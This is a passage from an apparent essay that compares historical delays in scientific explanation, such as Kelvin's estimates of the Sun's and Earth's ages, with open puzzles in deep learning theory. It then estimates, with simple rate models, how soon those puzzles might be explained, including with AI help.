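The Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported in 1949 that lithium calmed patients with mania. Lithium affects several enzymes at the doses patients take, and researchers can't tell which one matters without knowing what goes wrong in bipolar disorder.

These three are famous partly because they are unusual. In 2012, Elisabet Gregori-Puigjané and colleagues estimated that 7% of approved drugs had no known primary target and up to 18% lacked a well-defined mechanism. Chemists design many modern drugs to act on a known target, so the explanation comes before the drug. Regulators ask for evidence that a drug is safe and works, but don't require a known mechanism.

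### Steam engines before thermodynamics

An invention can also work for a long time before anyone explains it. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712. Sadi Carnot published the first theory of what limits such engines in 1824, and Rudolf Clausius stated the two main laws of thermodynamics together in 1850, so the lag was 112 or 138 years, depending on which counts as the explanation. One thing missing was the conversion factor between heat and work. *The Source of Solar Energy, ca. 1840-1910* (Kragh, 2016) reports that Julius Robert Mayer calculated it at 3.65 joules per calorie and that James Joule soon got 4.24, compared with the modern value of 4.184.

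Engineers could then use the theory to calculate a limit that they could not have found by tinkering. No engine can turn more than a fraction $1 - T_c/T_h$ of its heat into work, where $T_h$ and $T_c$ are the absolute temperatures of the boiler and the condenser. With a boiler at 100 °C and a condenser at 30 °C, the limit is 19%, however well the engine is built. LeCun used the steam engine as an example in his reply to Rahimi. Simon and colleagues cite it, together with the airplane, as a precedent for deep learning, since in both cases the machine helped to motivate the theory. Such precedents show that a theory can come late and still be useful, but they give no reason to think that one always comes.

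### The Sun's energy

Thermodynamics also created the puzzle of what powers the Sun. Before the 1840s, the Sun's endless shining didn't seem to break any known law. Once physicists accepted that energy could not come from nothing, they had to explain what the Sun was using up. In an 1848 essay, Mayer ruled out chemical burning and proposed that meteors falling into the Sun heated it. The required mass would have shortened the year by about half a second, which disagreed with observation. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, had his own version of the theory and hoped for a while that Mercury's odd orbit was evidence of the meteors, but his calculations showed that the masses didn't match.

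In 1854 Hermann von Helmholtz proposed that the Sun shines because it is slowly shrinking. The gravitational energy available from pulling a uniform ball of gas together is

$$E = \frac{3}{5}\,\frac{GM^2}{R}$$

where $M$ and $R$ are the Sun's mass and radius. This comes to about $2.3\times10^{41}$ joules. The Sun radiates $3.8\times10^{26}$ joules per second, so the supply would last about 19 million years. Only half of it would in fact escape as light, because the rest stays in the Sun as heat.

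Kelvin adopted a form of this theory in 1862. The theory conflicted with Charles Darwin's estimate that erosion had taken about 300 million years to carve one English valley. Darwin was shaken enough to remove such figures from later editions of *On the Origin of Species*. Most physicists and astronomers accepted the contraction theory for more than forty years, although nobody had seen the Sun shrink. Kelvin later estimated that the Sun's radius was shrinking by 35 meters a year, which would narrow its disk by about a hundredth of an arcsecond over a century, far too little for anyone to notice.

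The theory was wrong because it left out an energy source that nobody knew about. Kelvin had made his forecast conditional on there being no "sources now unknown to us". Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity in 1896, and in 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde announced that radium constantly gives off heat. Several people proposed that radioactivity powered the Sun, which was also wrong. The Sun is mostly hydrogen, and the energy source of stars seemed to speed up with temperature, which radioactive decay doesn't do. According to *Solar Neutrino Physics*, Niels Bohr suggested that energy might be conserved only on average, and that this might help power the stars.

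Three results from outside astronomy helped explain how the Sun produces its energy. Einstein showed in 1905 that mass can become energy. In 1920 Francis Aston found that four hydrogen nuclei weigh more than one helium nucleus, and Arthur Eddington realized that fusing hydrogen into helium would release about 0.7% of its mass as energy. Fusing the whole Sun would keep it shining for about 100 billion years, some 5,000 times longer than contraction could. In classical physics the nuclei would repel each other too strongly to fuse, but George Gamow showed in 1928 that quantum mechanics allows it. Hans Bethe worked out the reactions in 1938 and published them in 1939.

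A better model of the Sun's density or a better measurement of its brightness would have changed the contraction estimate of 19 million years by only a modest factor, far too little to reach the true age of 4.6 billion years.

### Kelvin's other mistake

Kelvin also estimated the age of the Earth, and people often blame that error on radioactivity too. American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth* (2007) argues that they are mistaken. Kelvin assumed that the Earth began hot throughout and lost heat only by conduction, as a solid does. The cooled outer layer then thickens with time, so the temperature rises less steeply with depth the older the planet is. Its age is

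$$t = \frac{T_0^2}{\pi\kappa g^2}$$

where $T_0$ is the starting temperature, $g$ the rise in temperature with depth and $\kappa$ a measure of how fast rock conducts heat. With 3,900 °C, 36 °C per kilometer and 37 square meters per year, the answer is about 100 million years. Kelvin gave a range of 24 to 400 million.

In that time, conduction could have brought heat to the surface only from about the outermost 100 kilometers. Radioactive heat from deeper down would not have reached the surface, so including it would hardly have changed Kelvin's answer. *A broader picture of Rutherford's geophysicists* (Stevenson, 2010) likewise argues that the main error was ignoring every way for heat to escape except conduction.

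John Perry, a former assistant of Kelvin's, pointed this out in 1895 using only known physics. If the Earth has a solid lid 50 kilometers thick over an interior that flows and mixes, the temperature gradient at the surface begins at 3,900/50 = 78 °C per kilometer. The whole interior then has to cool before the gradient can fall to 36 °C per kilometer, which takes roughly two billion years. Kelvin rejected the idea because tides showed the Earth to be as rigid as steel. Perry replied that rock can be rigid for a day and still flow over a billion years, but few people took notice.

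Kelvin made two similar-looking errors, and their agreement made him more confident in both. Correcting one required discoveries that were still decades away, but the other could be corrected by dropping an assumption.

### The argument over the Sun in 2026

Commenters on *The paper that killed deep learning theory* debated whether we can learn anything about neural networks from this history. Dmitry Vaintrob asked readers to imagine people who fear that the Sun will destroy the Earth and have only physics from before the Second World War. They have rough rules for how hot objects glow, an exact solution for the hydrogen atom, theories that hold in limiting cases, and instruments that show little more than spectra. None of these explains the Sun, but work on them led to a theory that does. Vaintrob sees counterparts in deep learning, such as the theory of very wide networks and toy models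 that learn modular addition. He argues that a young theory shouldn't be judged by how much of the final target it explains, because it will explain only tiny fractions until enough of its parts have been worked out.

The essay's author replied that physicists in the 1930s knew far more about the Sun than that. They knew what it was made of and had a good idea of its energy source, charts relating the brightness and temperature of stars, two candidates for what a dead star becomes, and a sense of the timescale. In 2016, deep learning theory had a counterpart only to the timescale, which was the fact that networks work. By 2026 it also had scaling laws, which resemble the charts, and perhaps rough counterparts to the end states of stars. It still had no counterparts to the Sun's composition and energy source, which would be the mechanisms by which training produces capable systems.

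The author thinks Kelvin is the better comparison, because no amount of theoretical work would have led him to the right age without radioactivity, relativity or quantum mechanics. The author favors much more theoretical research, but expects an ambitious theory to offer either a clearly new insight of that kind or surprising experimental results. Vaintrob accepted the historical corrections and called the original picture a cartoon.

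The two sides disagree mainly about the date. In 1935 physicists had nearly all the ingredients and needed to combine them, while in 1862 they lacked an ingredient that nobody suspected. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, written days later, moved some way toward Vaintrob's view. Its author had thought μP was one brilliant person's invention, but it turned out to have grown out of several years of work by different groups on how signals pass through wide networks.

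Neither date fits well. Kelvin lacked a fact about nature that only an experiment could have revealed. A neural network's update rule is fully known, so training can't have a hidden source of energy. If something like radioactivity is missing, it is probably in the data, which nobody wrote down as an equation. Perry's correction looks at least as relevant, because explaining the edge of stability meant dropping the assumption that curvature is constant and keeping one more term of a standard expansion.

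### How far the comparison holds

Deep learning has advantages that none of the historical cases had. An experimenter can save every weight at every training step, change one setting and rerun the experiment the same day, whereas nobody in 1930 could record the position of every electron in a piece of lead. A rival explanation of grokking can be tested in a day, while the Sudbury observatory took years to build.

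Knowing the equations also removes the longest part of several lags. Suppose the clock starts when the last missing piece arrived:

| Puzzle | Last missing piece | Remaining lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury's orbit | Special relativity, 1905 | 10 |
| The Sun's energy | Gamow's calculation, 1928 | 11 |
| Aspirin | Structure of prostaglandins, about 1960 | about 11 |
| Superconductivity | Quantum mechanics, 1926 | 31 |

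These figures make progress look better than it was, because only hindsight shows which piece completed an explanation. Superconductivity is the closest match to deep learning, since theorists had the equations for 31 years before they found the right description of many interacting parts.

However, the networks that deep learning theorists study keep changing. Lead was the same in 1957 as in 1911, but image networks with batch normalization gave way within a few years to transformers with layer normalization. If a theorist needs a decade to explain a phenomenon, people may have stopped using the network by then, and they may have lost interest in the question even earlier.

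The lack of a theory of data is a harder problem. Physicists can describe a crystal's lattice in a few numbers, but Simon and colleagues write that data distributions "have defied simple characterization", and they list a theory of natural data as an open direction. A commenter on *Quick Paper Review* notes that writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but nobody has a principled way to derive this from the three loss functions. The commenter thinks the weak links between theory and the largest models suggest that researchers should be studying data. The reviewer answers that the learning procedure must matter as well, because a rock does not generalize whatever data it is given. Both can be right, in which case a complete explanation needs a theory of data, which has barely begun, and a theory of learning.

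### What a hand-picked list can support

The seven resolved cases in the first table have an average lag of about 54 years. With the three open cases included, the Kaplan–Meier median is 74 years. Neither number can be used to estimate how long a scientific puzzle usually lasts, because this list overrepresents long-lived puzzles, as the lists of mathematical conjectures probably do.

If ten new puzzles arise in a science every year, and nine of them last a year while one lasts 50, the average lag is 5.9 years and the median is one. But a list of the puzzles open on a given day would include about nine short ones and 50 long ones, with an average lag of over 42 years. Histories of science have a similar bias, because people usually remember quickly explained puzzles as discoveries. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence of nuclear fission in December 1938, and Lise Meitner and Otto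 Frisch explained it within weeks. Jocelyn Bell Burnell noticed the first pulsar in 1967, and astronomers had agreed that it was a spinning neutron star by about the end of 1968.

These comparisons are also biased toward success. Simon and colleagues find it encouraging that major sciences usually took at least several decades to develop, but such a list leaves out attempts that never became major sciences. How long a puzzle lasted also depends on the dates chosen. The neutrino puzzle lasted one year counting to the right proposal and 33 counting to the test.

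These cases show how short and how long lags can be, but not the average lag, because the way cases are selected can distort how common long lags appear. For puzzles whose basic equations physicists already knew, the lags run from one year for the fractional quantum Hall effect to 31 for superconductivity and at least 40 for high-temperature superconductivity. The open deep learning cases, at roughly 5 to 10 years from recognition, are well within that range, so their age alone doesn't suggest that they are unusually hard.

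## What the record says about the field's pace

The age of the open puzzles doesn't show that the field is slow or that answers are close. People who have surveyed deep learning theory disagree on how much progress to expect in the next decade, and the ten sets of dates provide some evidence on who is right.

### The optimistic position

In April 2026 Simon and colleagues argued that a scientific theory of deep learning is already emerging, and listed ten open directions they expect it to solve in the next decade. Competent people have tried for decades without finding such a theory, but Simon's group replies that deep learning's practical success is comparatively recent. That success has drawn in researchers from physics, mathematics and neuroscience, and theorists can now check their ideas with quick experiments. *Quick Paper Review*, the critical response on LessWrong, agrees with this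 reply, which it summarizes as total effort so far being small relative to other sciences.

If more people and faster experiments help, later puzzles should have taken researchers less time to explain than earlier ones. The median time from recognition to a tested mechanism was about 2 years for the six phenomena recognized before 2020 and about 1.5 years for the four recognized later. The improvement is small, and three of the later four are the kind of narrow effect that theorists tend to explain quickly anyway.

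The dates of the predictive accounts are better evidence for the optimists. A predictive account of neural collapse appeared in 2021, one of the edge of stability in 2024, and a partial one of scaling laws in 2026. The edge of stability is probably the best example Simon's group has, and Jeremy Cohen, a member of the group, was first author of the main papers on it.

Four of the ten directions largely restate puzzles already in the record. These are why Adam and Muon beat SGD on language models, why sharpness rises and how it affects generalization, whether training minimizes some kind of complexity, and what determines the scaling exponents. They have been open for roughly 6 to 10 years. Some of the other directions would be hard to score even in 2036. One is the question of whether theorists can eliminate every hyperparameter, meaning every setting a person chooses before training, or whether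 some are irreducible.

### Explaining known facts

The LessWrong reviewer thinks this research has so far mainly been used to produce more research that can "retrodict known empirical phenomena", and has yielded little of practical use. Engineers told the reviewer that academic theories of this sort have not helped them with large language models.

The eight cases mostly support the first charge. In nearly all of them, the theorists already knew the curve they were trying to explain. Among the exceptions, Varma's group predicted ungrokking before anyone had reported it, and Li and Arora showed that a network with batch normalization can train normally while its learning rate grows exponentially, which hardly anyone would have guessed.

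But explaining a known fact can be strong evidence for a theory that has no constants to adjust, as with Einstein's formula for Mercury's orbit. Few theories of deep learning give numbers for ordinary networks without such constants. This seems a more serious weakness than a theory appearing after the observation it explains.

The reviewer's counterexample is research on superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. The toy models in that work use much simpler mathematics than most deep learning theory. They led to sparse autoencoders, which separate a network's internal activity into features, and at least one leading AI company uses variants of them in production. Sparse autoencoders help people inspect a trained network, but they don't explain why training produced it. The reviewer also points out that the theory Simon's group wants would not reveal which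 algorithm a particular network has learned. Simon's group largely accepts this, and compares its work to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's behavior to psychology.

### Effects that rarely occur in practice

Jeffares and van der Schaar are more concerned with which puzzles people choose. They argue that many researchers study effects that rarely turn up in real training, such as double descent, grokking and the lottery ticket hypothesis. Of these, only double descent and grokking are among the eight cases here. The other six cases either occur in ordinary training or concern why it works.

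The objection has held up fairly well for grokking. In November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still described it as almost exclusive to closed-domain settings, while noting conceptually similar behavior in general-purpose language models. Rival explanations also keep appearing. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) attributes grokking mainly to low-loss regions that don't line up, which is more likely when the training data carry little information relative to what the model can express. On this account, weight decay, learning rate and initial weights are secondary and can't produce grokking by themselves.

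Jeffares and van der Schaar do see value in the by-products of this research. Work on grokking led to a more stable version of the softmax, for example, and later work showed that a model's performance on unfamiliar kinds of data can keep improving after its ordinary validation score has leveled off. They recommend that researchers register their hypotheses in advance, share code for the standard examples and compare rival explanations directly. Direct comparison would help with grokking, for which a survey lists eleven proposed mechanisms.

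Even if they are right about usefulness, the record still looks slow without the edge cases. Excluding double descent and grokking raises the rate of predictive accounts only from 0.014 to 0.017 per puzzle-year, and lowers the rate of tested mechanisms from 0.51 to 0.43.

### A forecast from the rate

If researchers resolve puzzles at a constant rate $r$ per year, the chance that they resolve a given open puzzle within $t$ years is

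$$P(t) = 1 - e^{-rt}$$

The rates here are the resolutions per puzzle-year from the comparison of the eight lags. With $rt = 0.14$, the chance of a predictive account within ten years is $1 - e^{-0.14}$, or about 13%.

| Marker | Rate per year | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested mechanism | 0.51 | 78% | 92% | 99% |
| Predictive account | 0.014 | 4% | 7% | 13% |
| Settled, at the highest plausible rate | 0.04 | 11% | 18% | 33% |

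The forecast assumes that the rate is the same for every puzzle and doesn't change as a puzzle ages, that new puzzles resemble these ten, and that researchers put in about as much effort as before. The constant rate fits the data on tested mechanisms only roughly. It implies that 47% of puzzles would still lack a tested mechanism after 1.5 years and 8% after five years, but the actual figures were 30% and 10%.

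The forecast for predictive accounts is much less certain because it is based on one success. The 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 0.0003 to 0.075 per year, so the ten-year chance could be from under 1% to 53%.

The same formula gives a rough test of the ten directions, if solving one is about as hard as reaching a predictive account. At the past rate, theorists would solve one or two of the ten by 2036. Solving half by then would require a rate of about 0.07 per year, which is five times the past rate and close to the top of the interval. Solving nine would require 0.23 per year. The record therefore doesn't rule out solving half the list within a decade, but it gives little reason to expect more.

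### Broad questions and new puzzles

A rate drawn from narrow puzzles will probably overstate how fast people answer broad ones. "Why do overparameterized networks generalize?" contains several narrower questions, about the data, the architecture, the optimizer and the meaning of simplicity. Suppose a broad question has five independent parts, and researchers find a tested mechanism for each at a rate of 0.51 per year. Each part has a 78% chance of being answered within three years, but the chance that all five are answered by then is 29%. The average wait rises from 2 years for one part to 4.5 years for all five.

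The parts of a broad question may also depend on one another. A single theory could then answer several at once, but if one part has to come first, as a theory of natural data might, work on the rest could stall. Few broad questions separate as cleanly as the edge of stability, where theorists explained the level at which sharpness stops rising without having to know why it rises.

New puzzles also keep appearing. The ten phenomena gained recognition between September 2016 and March 2022, or about 1.8 per year. If puzzles kept arriving at that rate and researchers found predictive accounts, meaning theories that give correct numbers, for 1.4% of the open ones each year, the number without such an account would grow to about 130. The number without a tested mechanism would level off at three or four, because researchers find mechanisms much faster.

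Larger models are one source of new puzzles. Simon's group describes evidence that networks trained on different data come to represent the world in similar ways as they grow, even when one learns from images and another from text. Researchers could see this clearly only after several years of scaling. As with flatness, the apparent similarity depends heavily on which measure researchers use to compare two networks.

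### What carried over to large language models

Theorists developed most of the explanations on small networks. Some hold in language models and others don't seem to, but hardly any have changed how people train those models.

| Explanation | Evidence in language models | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillations hold sharpness near $2/\eta$ | Tested on small networks only | None so far |
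| Near-zero eigenvalues cause double descent | Peak generally absent | None |
| Efficient circuits replace memorized ones in grokking | Similar behavior in some models | None so far |
| Induction heads copy earlier patterns | Present in models with up to 13 billion weights | None so far |
| Normalization stops activations from growing | Replacements that limit extreme values work with up to 70 billion weights | Normalization is optional |
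| Early curvature falls with the loss | Seen in models with up to 410 million weights | Suggests warmup schedules, but they still need tuning |
| Flat minima generalize better | Almost no correlation among 50 copies of BERT | None for language models |
| Maximal update parameterization | Settings carried over from 40 million to 6.7 billion weights | Less tuning of large models |

The last row is the clearest success. Another is the explanation of how the learning rate should scale with batch size in SGD, which led to a different rule for Adam. Goyal's group raised the learning rate in proportion to the batch size when training with SGD, and theorists later derived this rule by treating SGD as an approximation to a continuous random process. In 2022 Malladi and colleagues extended the argument to Adam and found that the learning rate should instead grow with the square root of the batch size.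 For a batch 32 times larger, the SGD rule multiplies the learning rate by 32, and the Adam rule multiplies it by about 5.7.

The most useful result is probably the scaling laws, which companies use to decide how to divide computing power between a larger model and more data. A regularity can therefore be useful long before anyone explains it.

Whether more explanations will carry over depends partly on the Discretization Hypothesis, a name Simon's group gave to the idea that a practical network is a noisy approximation to an infinitely large one, much as a weather model on a grid approximates continuous air. Many theorists believe this. If they are right, theories of infinite networks should become more accurate as models grow. The hypothesis would be false if finite size gave a general benefit that nothing else can provide. Nobody has yet stated it precisely or proved it.

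### Whether AI changes the rate

The forecast assumes that people do the research as they did before 2026, which is already untrue. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed look inside a company. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and AI tentatively accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Neither figure measures progress in explaining how models behave. *TasteVal* (Sherburn 2026) tested skills closer to explanatory work, designing experiments and interpreting them. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same result as the best human expert with less than half the computing power. But the test supplied the research problem, and choosing a good one is a separate skill. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and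 colleagues 2026) compared AI agents' proposals with what researchers went on to publish. The agents matched the broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches.

In mathematics the change is much larger. According to djbinder, AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. One was the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem, on November 20. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report that OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to a model and released results on 372 of them, about 9%. At Hisano and Sornette's rate of 0.01 per year, mathematicians would have needed almost ten years to resolve that share.

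No 2026 paper has turned up in which AI supplied the main idea for explaining any of the eight puzzles. The closest is *Deep lifts* (2026), which studies why networks generalize even when their weights are chosen at random from those that fit the data. AI suggested a new definition of stability that simplified its proofs. Researchers studying grokking have recently reported using AI for code and plots, for organizing a proof, or for a computer-checked proof. The automated research system described in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) proposed grokking experiments, such as raising the learning rate fivefold in short bursts, but these proposals don't explain grokking. In *VALG* (2026), AI agents worked on open problems in machine learning theory outside the eight puzzles.

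The past rate is therefore probably too low for tested mechanisms, which usually need a proof or a small experiment, and AI is good at both. Researchers already found these quickly, so the gain may be modest, and there is more room to speed up predictive accounts. Doubling their rate would raise the ten-year chance from 13% to 24%, and a tenfold increase would raise it to 75%. The mathematical results make a tenfold increase conceivable, but they started from precise statements to prove, and a theorist of grokking or flatness first has to work out what to prove. A proof may also fail to explain its result. Akhil Mathew, a mathematician who suggested one of the problems that AI solved in 2026, told Fortune (2026) that current models give the "how" without the "why".
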